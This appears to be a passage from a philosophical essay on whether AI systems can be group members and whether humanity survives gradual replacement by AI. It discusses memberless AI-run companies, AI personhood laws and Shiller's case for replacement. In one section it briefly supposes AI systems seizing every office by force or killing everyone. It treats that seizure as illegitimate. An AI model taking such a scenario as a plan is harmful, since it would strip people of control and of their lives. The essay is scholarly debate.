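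Epstein's second profile covers "extra essentials", such as powers, rights and norms, that every group of a given kind has but that play no part in its construction. For example, a faculty committee at his university can set up subcommittees, and a band of street musicians should not block traffic. A species has no such extras. If humanity is the victim of a crime against humanity, it has a claim to certain treatment, so "humanity" in that phrase means more than *Homo sapiens*.

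The anchor profile lists the facts that put the other conditions in place. The faculty handbook anchors most of the committee's conditions, while a long history of people playing music in the street anchors the band's. No treaty or custom makes a human child part of the species. But to the extent that humanity is a moral or legal category, laws and practices help anchor its membership conditions, and people could change them.

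Epstein's fourth profile lists a group's important accidental properties, which it could lack and still exist. He observes that we might give a full account of what makes birds the same or different without mentioning that they fly, but an explanation of birds that left out flight would be a poor one. Kiwis are birds even though they cannot fly. Similarly, reason, art and flourishing may be the most important things about humanity, and the reason we want it to last, without being conditions of its existence.

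If that is right, humanity survives the Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth, though in terrible condition. Even someone who thinks reasoning is humanity's function should hesitate to say that the virus ends humanity. Epstein notes that members of a functional kind can malfunction, and that something can belong to such a kind even if it never works properly. Just as a broken clock is still a clock, humanity might still exist in a broken state after losing its reason.

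Finneron-Burns notes that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, so that humanity ends when nobody flourishes, or it might only be what gives humanity its value. She finds it unclear which of these Frick believes, but his wording suggests the second. He thinks humanity's value gives us a reason to keep it flourishing, and not just to see that it "grimly soldiers on". This contrast makes sense only if humanity could survive without flourishing.

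Bostrom also separates the two questions. Finneron-Burns quotes his view that a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence" would be an existential catastrophe, and takes this as evidence that more matters than the survival of *Homo sapiens*. It is evidence of that, but Bostrom does not have to say that humanity has ended in such a future. In his definition, which Sauchelli quotes, a risk is existential if it threatens either the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, and the miserable future meets the second condition.

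A definition based on value is useful to Finneron-Burns because she wants to know what we should try to save, and it draws attention to losses that a count of living bodies would miss. Thomasson would allow her to define a term for that purpose. Sauchelli, who starts from theories of what we are, says his project is different from hers. We confuse the two projects only if we treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. For example, Finneron-Burns writes that, on her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her definition implies that humanity has ended either way, but it does not settle whether the two outcomes are equally bad, because something that is not humanity might still be worth having.

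The word "humanity" may refer to more than one thing, such as a species and a community of moral agents. These could have shared nearly all their members until now and still be distinct, as Ana's committee and the chess club were in year 1. We would have to choose which one we mean by "humanity" only when something joined one and not the other.

Epstein defines a social group as something that people, and only people, constitute at every time and in every possible situation in which the group exists. Nations and universities do not qualify. Humanity seems to, but if it could ever include members who were not people, then it is not a social group in his sense even today, when all its members are people.

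## Whether an AI system can be a member

Filling a role in a group, being a member of it and being one of us are different things, and an AI system might achieve one of them without the others. A photocopier, for example, does useful work for a committee without belonging to it. A university department can belong to the Institute of Philosophy in London without being a human being. A newborn baby is one of us but does no work for any group.

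AI systems can almost certainly fill roles. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks of people and machines, gives managerial work, clinical decisions and brainstorming as examples. It treats a mixed group as a network with more than one type of node. But a node in network science can be anything that interacts with the rest of the network, whereas a node in Ritchie's theory is a position that a member occupies. So the review is evidence that AI systems perform roles in groups, but it isn't evidence that they are members.

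*Cognition spaces* (2026) describes how José Halloy and his co-workers put autonomous robots among living insects. The mixed groups reached consensus in the same way as groups of insects alone, and the paper counts the robots as functional parts of the group rather than outside controllers. But a functional part of a group is not necessarily a member of it. Cho's arm, for example, is a functional part of a committee when it writes the minutes, but it is not a committee member.

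Suppose that Fay leaves Ana's committee at the end of year 4, and a language model takes over the minutes and letters. In one version, Dev opens the program when he needs it, as he would a word processor. In another, the town amends its charter to let an AI system hold the secretary's post, with a vote, and appoints this one. (The amendment lifts the node restriction that reserved the post for adult residents.) The program might write the same letters in both versions, but it could count as a member only in the second.

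### Agents designated to contribute

Strohmaier (2019), in *Group Membership and Parthood*, offers a definition that can be applied to both versions. A part of a group is a member of it if and only if:

1. it is an agent, and
2. someone has appropriately designated it to contribute to the group's functioning.

Strohmaier builds the definition from three simpler proposals that fail on their own. One is Hawley's suggestion that a group's rules determine which of its parts are members. He imagines that Congress and the other necessary bodies go mad and change the law to make some stones the members of the Supreme Court. He thinks the stones would still not be members, because only certain kinds of thing can be.

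Effingham considered restricting membership to persons, which would exclude stones and hands. Strohmaier restricts it to agents, but this is not enough either. A professor whose department belongs to the Institute of Philosophy is an agent and a part of the Institute, but that does not make her a member of it.

The last proposal, which draws on Achille Varzi's work, is that members are the parts of a group that play a functional role. But this would make a reader's hand a member of a reading group when it holds the door open for the others. Strohmaier therefore combines the three ideas. He also specifies that members are designated *to contribute* rather than *as members*, since the definition would otherwise be circular.

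On this definition, the program that Dev opens like a word processor is not a member, because nobody has designated it to do anything. The program that the town appoints meets the second condition, so its membership depends on whether it is an agent and a part of the committee. It does not have to be human, since a university department can be a member without being human.

The definition may count too many agents as members. A law clerk at the Supreme Court researches cases and drafts opinions. She is an agent, and a justice has formally appointed her to help the court do its work, but she is not a member of the court. Strohmaier could deny that she is part of the court, though this would be odd given that he counts a reader's hand as part of a reading group. Or he could say that her appointment is not of the appropriate kind. He would then have to explain which appointments are appropriate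 without defining them as the ones that make people members.

Tuomela's idea of posts that carry tasks and rights suggests a better way to tell members from non-members, by their rights rather than by how much work they do. A justice's clerk may do more of the writing than the justice, but only the justice has a vote. Likewise, an AI system that drafts every letter a committee sends could still be only its clerk. If the system has a vote that counts towards the committee's decisions, it is much harder to deny that it is a member.

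Berrutti Bartesaghi (2026), in *Constituted Group Agents*, argues that members constitute a group without being parts of it, because accounts based on parthood cannot explain why membership is not transitive. Strohmaier designed his two conditions to solve this problem. Even if she is right, we could apply the same conditions to whatever constitutes a group, and we would still need to know whether an AI system is an agent.

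### What it takes to be an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to make things a certain way, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. These conditions do not include consciousness. The committee's program seems to meet them if it keeps track of which schools have applied, has the goal of answering every application, and sends the letters.

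It might only seem to meet them, however. Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List thinks an agent must have the right internal states, and that successful prediction is good evidence of them but not proof. On his view, a program could write letters that made perfect sense as the work of an agent and still not be one, if nothing inside it functioned as a goal.

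List also argues that groups are a precedent for artificial agents. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing goals and beliefs to them. He thinks that if we cannot explain their behaviour otherwise, we have a provisional reason to believe they really are agents. On this view, agency can exist in different kinds of "hardware": biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in groups. He suggests that a group agent is an AI system that runs on people.

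*Groups as Fictional Agents* (2025) argues that only individuals are real agents and that group agency is a useful fiction, because we can explain what groups do by analysing how individuals interact within them. If this is correct, committees are not evidence that there are agents other than humans and animals.

The objection does not apply directly to AI systems. List points out that members' attitudes and actions determine those of their group, whereas designers only cause an AI system to be as it is, much as parents influence a child who grows up to act for herself. Analysing the designers' interactions would not explain what the committee's program does today. So the program could be a real agent even if the committee is not, but an argument that it is one must rest on how the program works, not on the comparison with groups.

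Membership might also require more than minimal agency. List sets a higher standard for anything we hold responsible for its actions. It must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet this standard, though in 2021 he did not claim that any did. The standard is probably too high for membership in general, since young children belong to families and choirs before anyone holds them fully responsible. But a town could reasonably require it for membership of a committee that commits public money.

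Even if the program could not be responsible for a bad decision, the committee might be. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes the widespread view that a group agent can deserve blame when the blame we can assign to individuals is too little for the wrong done. If that view is right, the town could hold the committee to its promises without first deciding what kind of thing its secretary is.

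### Partners in conversation

In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab argues that chatbots based on large language models are social agents because they can hold conversations. He requires a chatbot to give coherent and relevant answers, to continue doing so for a reasonable time when the conversation takes unexpected turns, and to succeed often enough, which he suspects means about 70% of the time.

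He uses Epstein's distinction between grounding and anchoring. A chatbot's capacity to converse grounds the fact that it is a social agent, and people's beliefs, attitudes and practices anchor the principle that anything with this capacity is one. Both are necessary. Talking to a chair does not make it a partner in conversation, because it cannot answer. Chatbots would not be social agents either, however well they answered, if everybody regarded them as search engines that present results in sentences.

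AbuMusab's opponents hold what he calls threshold accounts, on which an agent needs beliefs, desires, intentions or consciousness. Kenneth Himma, for example, requires consciousness for any kind of agency. AbuMusab replies that social capacities evolved gradually and come in degrees. He thinks demanding every human mental capacity of a social agent is as wrong as denying that insects fly because they lack the hollow bones of birds.

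AbuMusab also cites a 2023 study that tested whether chatbots recognise what speakers imply. For example, if John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party and she says that she has to babysit, she implies that she isn't coming. GPT-4 recognised such implications 84% of the time, close to the human range of 86% to 92%, while most other models scored between 40% and 68%. He takes this to show that a system can take part in complicated conversations even if it lacks higher-order mental states, such as beliefs about what Jane believes.

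The evidence supports AbuMusab on conversation, but Himma's objection is about agency, and AbuMusab says at the outset that he assumes language models are agents. His argument can show that they are *social* agents only if they are agents already. Even a social agent may not be a member of a group, since the head of the school can talk with Ana's committee for years without joining it.

An experiment by Ouriel Grynszpan and colleagues (2019) bears on whether people experience machines as partners. Two participants, separated by a curtain, turned connected knobs so that each could feel the other's movements. Sometimes a robot secretly took over from one of them. Participants showed intentional binding, a sign of shared agency in which people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time, only when their partner was human. AbuMusab answers that turning knobs together tells us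 little about talking together, and that a chatbot with more human timing might produce a different result. He may be right, but only a further experiment could show it. In any case, how a partnership feels would not settle who belongs to a committee, since colleagues can work together for years without any sense of shared agency.

### Who may rebuke whom

Margaret Gilbert's theory links conversation to belonging more directly. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) calls two or more people who are jointly committed a "plural subject". In the basic case, people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and it is common knowledge among them that all have done so. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", that exchange is enough to commit them jointly.

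A joint commitment differs from a set of private decisions in two ways. Someone who has decided to have lunch at a certain café can change her mind whenever she likes, but the parties to a joint commitment can cancel it only together, unless they have agreed otherwise. They also gain the standing to demand that each party do their share, and to rebuke anyone who does not. Gilbert thinks this standing comes from the commitment itself and is not a moral matter, so a party to it need not meet List's higher standard of moral agency.

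Gilbert writes about people, but her theory does not seem to require that the parties be born rather than manufactured. In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a reply to Michael Bratman, she imagines a customer who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry tables and play string quartets together. The customer worries that Bratman's creatures, which have only interlocking personal intentions, might change their minds and leave, so she chooses creatures that understand joint commitments and can make them. Gilbert adds that such beings might be manufactured or might evolve. Her point is about human cooperation, and she does not claim that any existing machine can make joint commitments.

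Suppose Dev says to Eli and the program, "Shall we get through these applications by Friday?", and both say yes. The program has produced the right words, but whether it has expressed readiness to be committed depends on whether it has anything like a will to commit. In Gilbert's example, a woman decides to go to the Café Rosso but absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake by the standard of her own decision. If the program drops the applications on Wednesday, its designers may say it has malfunctioned, but it is less clear that it has gone against a decision of its own.

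Rebukes offer a practical test of joint commitment. If Dev and the program have one, the program must have the standing to rebuke Dev when he does nothing. Dev's complaint when the program does nothing by Friday isn't enough, because he may also complain about a broken printer. Many people who happily work with an AI system would not grant it the standing to rebuke them.

If the program's supplier replaces the underlying model on Wednesday, the town will have to decide whether its secretary has broken a commitment or whether a new secretary, which made no such commitment, has taken over the post.

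Failing Gilbert's test would not exclude AI systems from every group. A conscript belongs to his regiment although he never expressed readiness to join, and a baby belongs to a family. Gilbert's account fits a book club or a band better than a court, where membership depends on appointment. So the program could be a member of Ana's committee by appointment without being part of a plural subject with Dev and Eli.

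*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and machines can form a genuine collective agent, without any shared consciousness, if their goals align, their functions complement one another and their interaction is stable. It considers the objection of "cognitive bloat", that such criteria count too many things as part of an agent. But even if the criteria are right, meeting them shows only that the whole is an agent, not that each component is a member. For example, a pilot and an autopilot might together form an agent even though the autopilot is not a member of the crew.

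Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, assume that AI lacks consciousness and human-like intentionality, but think that its influence on decisions and outcomes obliges us to reconsider what a team member is. We could widen the term to include AI, but whether we should depends on what membership is for. An AI system easily qualifies if membership only records who contributes, but if it also determines who may vote and who is accountable for the result, a group such as a town has good reason to be more careful.

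### Companies without human members

American company law may already allow a group to continue with no human members. The owners of a limited liability company, or LLC, are called members, and its operating agreement can arrange its affairs in almost any way they like. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin allowed software to do business on its own account, and suggested an LLC with no members as a suitable legal form for such software.

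Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, develops the idea. Software is not a legal person, but an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. In outline, the method is this:

1. A human being founds an LLC.
2. The operating agreement provides that the company will act as a certain program directs.
3. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

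The company is still a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) concludes that software can in this way acquire basic legal personhood, "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

Many state statutes dissolve an LLC that has lost its last member unless it admits a new one within a set time. Bayern's second method avoids this problem. The founder sets up two companies, both controlled by the software, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, though no human belongs to either.

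These companies are the closest legal equivalent to an all-AI group, but the software is not a member of them. The memberless company has no members at all. Its program is more like the committee's voting procedure than like Dev, and is also the company's property in the version that Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* discusses from the standpoint of Swiss law. In the paired companies, the only members are companies. Bayern's argument therefore supports Costigan's claim that organised groups can exist without members more than it supports the claim that AI systems can be members.

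An AI system could still come close to holding a seat on Ana's committee if the charter allowed firms to hold posts. The town could appoint a company run by a program as secretary. The company would hold the post, but the program would write all its letters.

Some lawyers deny that a company can lawfully continue without members, though they may accept that software could effectively control a company that has members. Others expect judges to block the whole scheme. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, considers three reasons judges might do so: that his reading of the statutes departs too far from legal experience, that robots might take over the world, and that law exists to promote human rights rather than those of machines. He rejects all three as grounds for predicting what courts would do. The last two are more relevant to the separate question of whether courts *should*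 allow such companies.

Several American states have legislated against AI personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. That article, published at the end of June, lists Tennessee among the states with bills pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed one in April. Supporters of these laws worry that companies could escape responsibility by blaming their software (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

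Denying personhood to AI systems does not necessarily prevent them from running companies. According to its summary, the Missouri House bill *HB 1769* defines a person as a human being or any entity with legal personhood under state law, and excludes AI systems. An LLC controlled by a program would still be a person under this definition, because the company and the program are separate. A legislature that wanted to block Bayern's route would have to restrict who or what may direct a company, or require every company to have a human member.

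The Missouri bill would also declare AI systems non-sentient, as would the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. The Regulatory Review criticises laws of this kind as premature and too categorical. Although a legislature can decide who is a legal person, it cannot make a machine conscious or unconscious by statute, and on some views consciousness determines whether a machine could be one of us.

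### One of us

Strohmaier's conditions are not much help in deciding who belongs to humanity, because nobody designates a newborn baby to contribute to anything. He extends the conditions to races and gender groups, suggesting that their members contribute by upholding the norms associated with the group, but a baby does not uphold norms either. If humanity has members in anything like the ordinary sense, they qualify in some other way.

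Sauchelli starts with the question of what each of us is. According to animalism, we are human organisms. Some animalists say we are essentially *living* organisms and so cease to exist at death, while others say we can continue for a time as corpses. On either version, a non-biological AI system cannot be one of us.

Animalists can widen their view by replacing membership in our species with Sauchelli's broader property *H*. This "H-animalism" includes a later species that descended from ours and kept traits such as language and tool use, but it still excludes machines, however much of our culture they inherit.

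According to psychological theories, we are minds or selves. Supporters argue that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, many people would say that you had moved too. The theories differ over which mental states matter and what can have them. Some supporters hold that the relevant states, perhaps including consciousness, require biological material. Functionalists hold that what matters is how the states work together, so a digital system could have them.

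Sauchelli tests the theories with a case in which the environment deteriorates and people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with non-biological material. Eventually, only the nervous system or the upper part of the brain is still organic. H-animalists have to call this our extinction. He suspects that many writers on existential risk would not call it that, and he advises anyone who agrees with those writers to adopt a psychological theory.

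| What we are | People with replaced bodies | Conscious AI made of suitable biological material | Non-biological AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human organisms | Not us | Not us, unless it is a human organism | Not us |
| Organisms of our species or a properly related one | Not us | Not us, unless it is properly related | Not us |
| Minds that need biological material | Us | Possibly us | Not us |
| Minds as functionalists understand them | Us | Possibly us | Possibly us |

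The choice of theory affects what would count as a catastrophe. If functionalism is true and the AI systems have the right mental states, some of us might still exist in a future where only those systems remain. Sauchelli imagines that the systems tried to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and failed. On either form of animalism, we would be extinct in that future, whatever the machines had done or felt.

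Sauchelli doubts that any present AI system is one of us, because he is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have the kind of consciousness that characterises our identity. He does not argue for this doubt, and someone confident that functionalism is true of consciousness need not share it. He adds that AI systems might deserve moral consideration without being one of us, as at least some animals do.

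An answer to his question about what we are does not settle who belongs with us. If we are organisms, an oak tree is the same general sort of thing as we are, and if we are minds, a dolphin may be too, but that is not enough to make either one of us. The animalist narrows the category by also requiring membership in a species or a line of descent. The functionalist also requires mental states like ours, but minds on a distant planet might have those without any connection to human beings.

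Sauchelli can leave this gap open because his "us" is a sum, not a structured group, and a sum has no conditions for membership. A machine with a mind exactly like ours could still fail to belong to a lineage or a chain of generations if it had no connection with the people who came before it.

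## What each account says about a humanity made up of AI

Suppose each human generation is half the size of the one before, as roughly happens when women have one child each on average, and nobody kills or coerces anyone. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* describes this kind of extinction as a "gradual petering out of humanity".

Meanwhile, AI systems that have learned from human books, records and conversation take up the roles that people leave empty. They teach, settle disputes, run companies, do research, keep people company and train newer systems. Each has its own memory and its own career. (Without that assumption we could not count them, since a single model that holds a million conversations at once might be one candidate for membership or a million.)

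| Stage | People | AI systems | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 billion | 1 billion | 10% |
| Second | 100 million | 9.9 billion | 99% |
| Third | None | 10 billion | 100% |

Getting from the first stage to the second takes six or seven generations, and the human population takes about 27 more to fall to one person. The last column gives the AI share of everyone who fills a human role. The accounts disagree about whether the AI systems are also members of humanity.

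Philosophers do not seem to have applied theories of group persistence to a case like this. Sauchelli asks which AI systems could be one of us, but he starts from theories of what each person is. Finneron-Burns considers a world of conscious machines, but uses it to test definitions of humanity. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from the accounts, and the accounts' defenders might dispute them.

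### The verdicts

| Account of humanity | 10% AI | 99% AI | 100% AI | The result assumes that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum, set or plurality | Already ended | Already ended | Already ended | Humanity is exactly the people alive at one moment, so it ended with the next death |
| A name for whoever is alive | Names people, perhaps AI systems too | The same | Names AI systems or nothing | Usage settles whether "humanity" covers AI systems |
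| Changeable sum, set of pairs or sum of stages | Survives | Survives | Survives or ends, depending on the sequence | Usage settles which sequence is humanity |
| Momentary groups with counterparts | "Humanity has survived" is true | True in most contexts | True if we care about roles, false if we care about bodies | No group strictly lasts, and context settles which similarities count |
| Structured whole with positions open to AI | Survives | Survives | Survives | Humanity has a structure, and its positions never all fall empty |
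| Structured whole with positions for human beings only | Survives | Survives, perhaps with many vacancies | Ends | The restriction belongs to the structure |
| Founding act or decision procedure | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Nobody founded humanity, and it has no procedure for deciding anything |
| Norms that members uphold | Survives | Survives | Survives | The AI systems accept the norms, and the norms admit them as members |
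| Abstract group that can lack members | Survives | Survives | Survives without members | The AI systems uphold the norms but do not belong |
| Species | Survives | Survives | Ends | Only descent makes something part of the species |
| Intelligent life or moral agents from Earth | Survives | Survives | Survives | The AI systems are intelligent, or are moral agents |
| Chain of generations | Survives | Survives | Survives | Training counts as teaching |
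| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Survives | Survives | Ends | Enough people still flourish at 99% |

There is less agreement at 10% and 99% than there seems to be. One set of pairs matches each moment with the human beings alive then, and another matches it with those human beings and the AI systems. The two sets have differed since the first AI system took up a role, and someone who says that humanity survives at 99% may mean either. The hundred million people left at that point are all of humanity on the first set and one per cent of it on the second.

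Wilhelm's counterpart theory gives an odd result if AI systems replace every human. A group's counterpart at an earlier time is whichever group then resembles it most, so ten billion AI systems would be bound to have a counterpart today. That counterpart is the human population if we care about who teaches and who judges, but presumably some collection of today's computers if we care about what the members are made of.

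Costigan holds that organised groups are abstract. If so, humanity might still exist with no members after AI had replaced every human, so long as the AI systems respected the norms behind it. Kaspers and colleagues count the dead as a social group whether or not dead people still exist as persons. Human beings might likewise remain a social group if AI systems tended their graves and carried out their wills. People who hope that humanity will survive do not usually have this kind of survival in mind.

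### Why the last one per cent matters

An account can require human beings without requiring that they make up any particular share of humanity. The AI share would also be 99% if nine billion people lived among 891 billion AI systems, and nobody would think the species was in danger. A hundred million people is a much smaller population, but still far more than were alive for most of the history of *Homo sapiens*. If humanity is a species, it survives the fall from nine billion people to a hundred million and ends when the last person dies.

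Finneron-Burns's definition puts the end slightly earlier, because she thinks humanity is over once too few people remain to flourish or to carry on science and culture. If ten thousand people remained in a world of ten billion, AIs would make up 99.9999% of the population. Those people might live very well with machines to look after them, and Shiller sees no reason why the last human beings should be lonely, since they would have their artificial progeny for company. But they might no longer be making any of the scientific discoveries.

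For accounts based on structure or norms, the important changes may come before the last human dies. While a hundred million people are left, they can hold some of the posts, correct a system that has misunderstood a human practice, and refuse to recognise an AI judge. If they gradually stop doing these things, most of the change happens between 10% and 99% replacement, and the last human's death may not alter any institution.

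Someone who thinks that humanity depends on people being in charge should therefore worry more about the second stage than the third. Sauchelli cites a 2025 paper by Cappelen and colleagues that counts loss of autonomy, along with extinction and near-extinction, as a way for humanity not to survive. In that sense, humanity could fail to survive even with a hundred million people still alive. Those people could still start having larger families again, which would be impossible once humanity was 100% AI.

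### The argument for survival

A defender of survival at 100% can argue as follows:

1. Humanity is a group whose identity lies in its structure, roles or norms.
2. AI systems can occupy the positions in this group.
3. They come to occupy all of them by a route that preserves the group's identity.
4. So humanity survives when AI systems occupy all its positions.

If the argument were about Ana's committee instead of humanity, every premise could be true. The town would have to amend its charter and then elect AI systems to the three posts one at a time.

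The first premise is hard to apply to humanity because the theories behind it are mostly about smaller and tidier groups, such as the pick-up basketball teams, families and rock bands in Hanschmann's examples. Humanity's structure, if it has one, might be the thin one of elders who rear children. But that structure does not join people into a single whole, and two unconnected colonies of AI systems could each have it by training their successors. Or it might be the thick structure of trade, law, science and shared records, which does join people together but has existed on a world scale for only a few centuries. The AI systems would then be continuing something like world society, which did not exist in Alfenus's day and long left out the Tasmanians. World society might be well worth keeping, but its survival would not be the survival of humanity.

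Fine allows a group to change its structure as well as its members, so perhaps humanity had the thin structure for most of its history and has since acquired the thick one. In that case we need a principle that determines which structured whole is humanity's manifestation at each time. For the past, the obvious principle is descent, on which humanity at any time is whatever the human beings then alive make up. But at 100% replacement there are no human beings left, so that principle picks out nothing. To include the AI systems, we would need a principle that uses descent until they arrive and roles from then on. Such a principle may well exist, but it looks made up to get the desired answer.

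The first premise is most plausible if humanity is a chain of generations, and people belong to it by learning a way of life from those who came before. Both Alfenus and the Tasmanians belong to that chain, and AI systems might be able to join it. The chain depends on the roles of teacher and learner, which different kinds of thing might fill, though it is not quite a structure or a set of norms.

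The second premise depends on whether there are node restrictions, which limit who or what can fill a role. Until recently, only human beings could teach a class, judge a case or make a promise, so few laws or customs needed to reserve these roles for them. Lasagni's test allows any change that a structure's grounds do not rule out, so the lack of an explicit restriction might leave these roles open to AI. But that is a weak basis for such a large conclusion, because someone who wrote "anyone may apply" a hundred years ago did not mean to include software. Other roles, such as biological mother, seem closed to machines by nature.

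Even where nothing excludes AI systems, they may be the wrong sort of thing to form a group. Markets and transport systems also have social structures, but Lasagni says that organised groups differ from them in having only individuals or groups in their nodes. If AI systems do not count as individuals, replacing every member with AI systems would leave a working social structure but no social group. List's case for treating some AI systems as agents supports the second premise.

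Fine's theory gives less support to the idea of a humanity made up of AI than it might seem to. He takes the matter of a social group to include both people and other things involved in their dealings, such as buildings and perhaps cultural artefacts. An AI system could therefore be part of humanity without being a member, as a building is part of All Souls College. But few people would think that the college could continue as a building alone.

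The third premise concerns how the replacement happens. The gradual case does well on two of the factors that Ritchie thinks may matter, causal origin and members' intentions. The AI systems got their abilities from human beings, who left their places empty and mostly welcomed the replacements.

It is less clear that training is the right kind of causal link. A child learns to speak from people who answer her, correct her and want her to join in. A language model learns mainly from text that was mostly not written for it, much like the strangers who find a defunct club's minutes and start following its rules. But the systems in the gradual case also work beside people for generations. People correct them, complain about them and trust them with more as they improve, which is much closer to an apprenticeship. By the third stage, every AI system's training could be traced back through earlier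 systems to human teachers.

Someone who already thinks of humanity as a chain of teaching has good reason to accept the conclusion, if the AI systems are individuals that can learn in the relevant sense. The argument gives others little reason to adopt that view of humanity.

### Overnight, by force and side by side

Suppose instead that the change happens overnight. No AI system has ever filled a human role, but then a disease kills all nine billion people, and machines that have learned from human culture take over their roles. An account that requires only continuous structure can allow this, provided that the machines take over at the moment the people die. The chain of generations probably breaks, because although the machines have read what people wrote, nobody has watched them work or accepted them as colleagues.

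When Ana's whole committee resigns on the same day, the town can still uphold the charter and say who the new members are. After the epidemic, nobody is left to do this for the machines. It would help if people had foreseen the disease and named the machines as their heirs, since the machines would then at least have an appointment. It would also make a difference if the disease struck at the second stage, because the remaining 9.9 billion AI systems could carry on in a place people had accepted for generations.

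AI systems might also take the positions by force. If a burglar ties Dev up and signs the committee's letters, the burglar does not become chair, because the charter gives the post to whoever wins the election. By the same reasoning, machines that seized every office on Earth might not hold any of them. On an account based on norms, humanity at 100% would then be a set of posts that no one rightfully holds.

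William of Normandy took the English crown by force in 1066, but he was still king of England because enough people came to treat him as king. Most of the English were alive to do so, whereas if machines killed everyone, only the machines would be left to recognize themselves as the rightful holders of anything.

Theories that ignore how members got their places allow humanity to survive in more cases. Sauchelli points out that, on some psychological theories, conscious superintelligent creatures made of suitable biological material might be some of us. If they eliminated or dominated all *Homo sapiens*, that need not be an existential risk to all of us, although he accepts that violent destruction might be a catastrophe. This is less shocking than it sounds, because humanity would also survive if half its members murdered the other half, and nobody would think that its survival excused the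 murders.

Suppose a million people withdraw to remote islands, where they farm, marry and bring up children. They have no contact with the rest of the world, where AI systems run the courts, universities, companies and archives. This is fission like that of the Sugababes, because the islanders continue the human line of descent and the AI systems continue the institutions.

Humanity lives on the islands if it is a species, but it is wherever the AI systems are if it is its institutions. In the second case, the islanders have left humanity because they no longer hold any position in its institutions. That is very hard to believe, since the Tasmanians belonged to humanity throughout their isolation. This counts strongly against identifying humanity with its institutions, even for someone who accepts the same kind of account for courts and committees.

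The chain of generations gives a better answer. It rules out the AI systems being humanity instead of the islanders, because both learned from the same earlier people. If the AI systems really have joined the chain, they and the islanders are one humanity in two places, and the islanders belong to it as the Tasmanians did. If the AI systems have not joined, the islanders are all of humanity.

Nozick's theory allows the stranger possibility that the AI systems become humanity only when the islanders die out. While the islanders are alive, they may continue humanity more closely than the AI systems do. Once they are gone, the AI systems have no closer rival, so they become humanity if they continue it closely enough. The last islander might reasonably doubt that her death could turn the AI systems into humanity.

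### Survival without much worth having

Suppose AI systems have replaced every human, and none of them are conscious. They still hold trials, mark one another's essays, elect officials and lay wreaths at war memorials. They fill every post and enforce every norm. If structure is enough for a group to survive, humanity has survived, but this would not reassure someone who had spent her life trying to prevent human extinction.

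Critics can therefore object that structure alone makes survival too easy, because it does not preserve what people want when they want humanity to survive. Easy survival does no harm in the case of a committee, because Ana's life goes on after she resigns and the school still gets its grant as long as someone keeps paying it. But people want humanity to last partly for the sake of those who will be alive, and in this case there is nobody whose life can go well or badly.

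A structuralist might answer by requiring the occupants of the structure's positions to be conscious, which rules out the unfeeling machines. But restrictions on who can occupy a position normally come from the structure's grounds, such as a charter or a custom. If the only reason for this restriction is that survival would otherwise be worthless, the structuralist is using a judgement about value to decide whether the group still exists.

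It seems better to accept that humanity could survive in this way and deny that this refutes the account. A theory of persistence is about whether something still exists, not whether its survival is good. For example, a family firm can survive as just a name on a letterhead, which may disappoint the family. But if humanity's survival can be worthless, the structuralist can't treat a proof that humanity survives the replacement of all its members as a reason, by itself, to welcome that future.

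People may also be able to have what they want without the group surviving. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that constructing beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could give our own lives more meaning. One of his reasons concerns what he calls a collective afterlife, meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. This definition doesn't require those lives to belong to the same group as ours, so AI successors with human-like lives could provide a collective afterlife even if humanity had ended. The unfeeling machines probably could not provide one, even if humanity had survived.

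### Shiller's defence of replacement

Shiller regards replacement as the extinction of our species and thinks we should bring it about. He does not claim that humanity would survive once all its members were AI.

Shiller begins with a principle that most people accept. We should not improve our own lives in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit us, even if our choice also affects which people will exist. It would be wrong, for example, to go on warming the planet for profit on the grounds that the people who suffer most would not otherwise have been born. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept its positive counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make later generations much better off, even if this changes who will exist.

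He gives two reasons for linking the principles. First, if our choices determine who will exist, we can rarely make any particular future person worse off. A duty not to lower future well-being must then be a duty not to choose the less happy population, and it is hard to see how that differs from a duty to choose the happier one. Second, nearly every policy with large effects on the future does some harm, so if benefits could never outweigh harms, we could adopt almost none of them.

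Shiller then assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our failings, such as cruelty and decline with age. Human beings also need a lot of food and land. He concludes that once the same resources could support much better artificial lives, we should let our species die out and use the resources for those lives instead.

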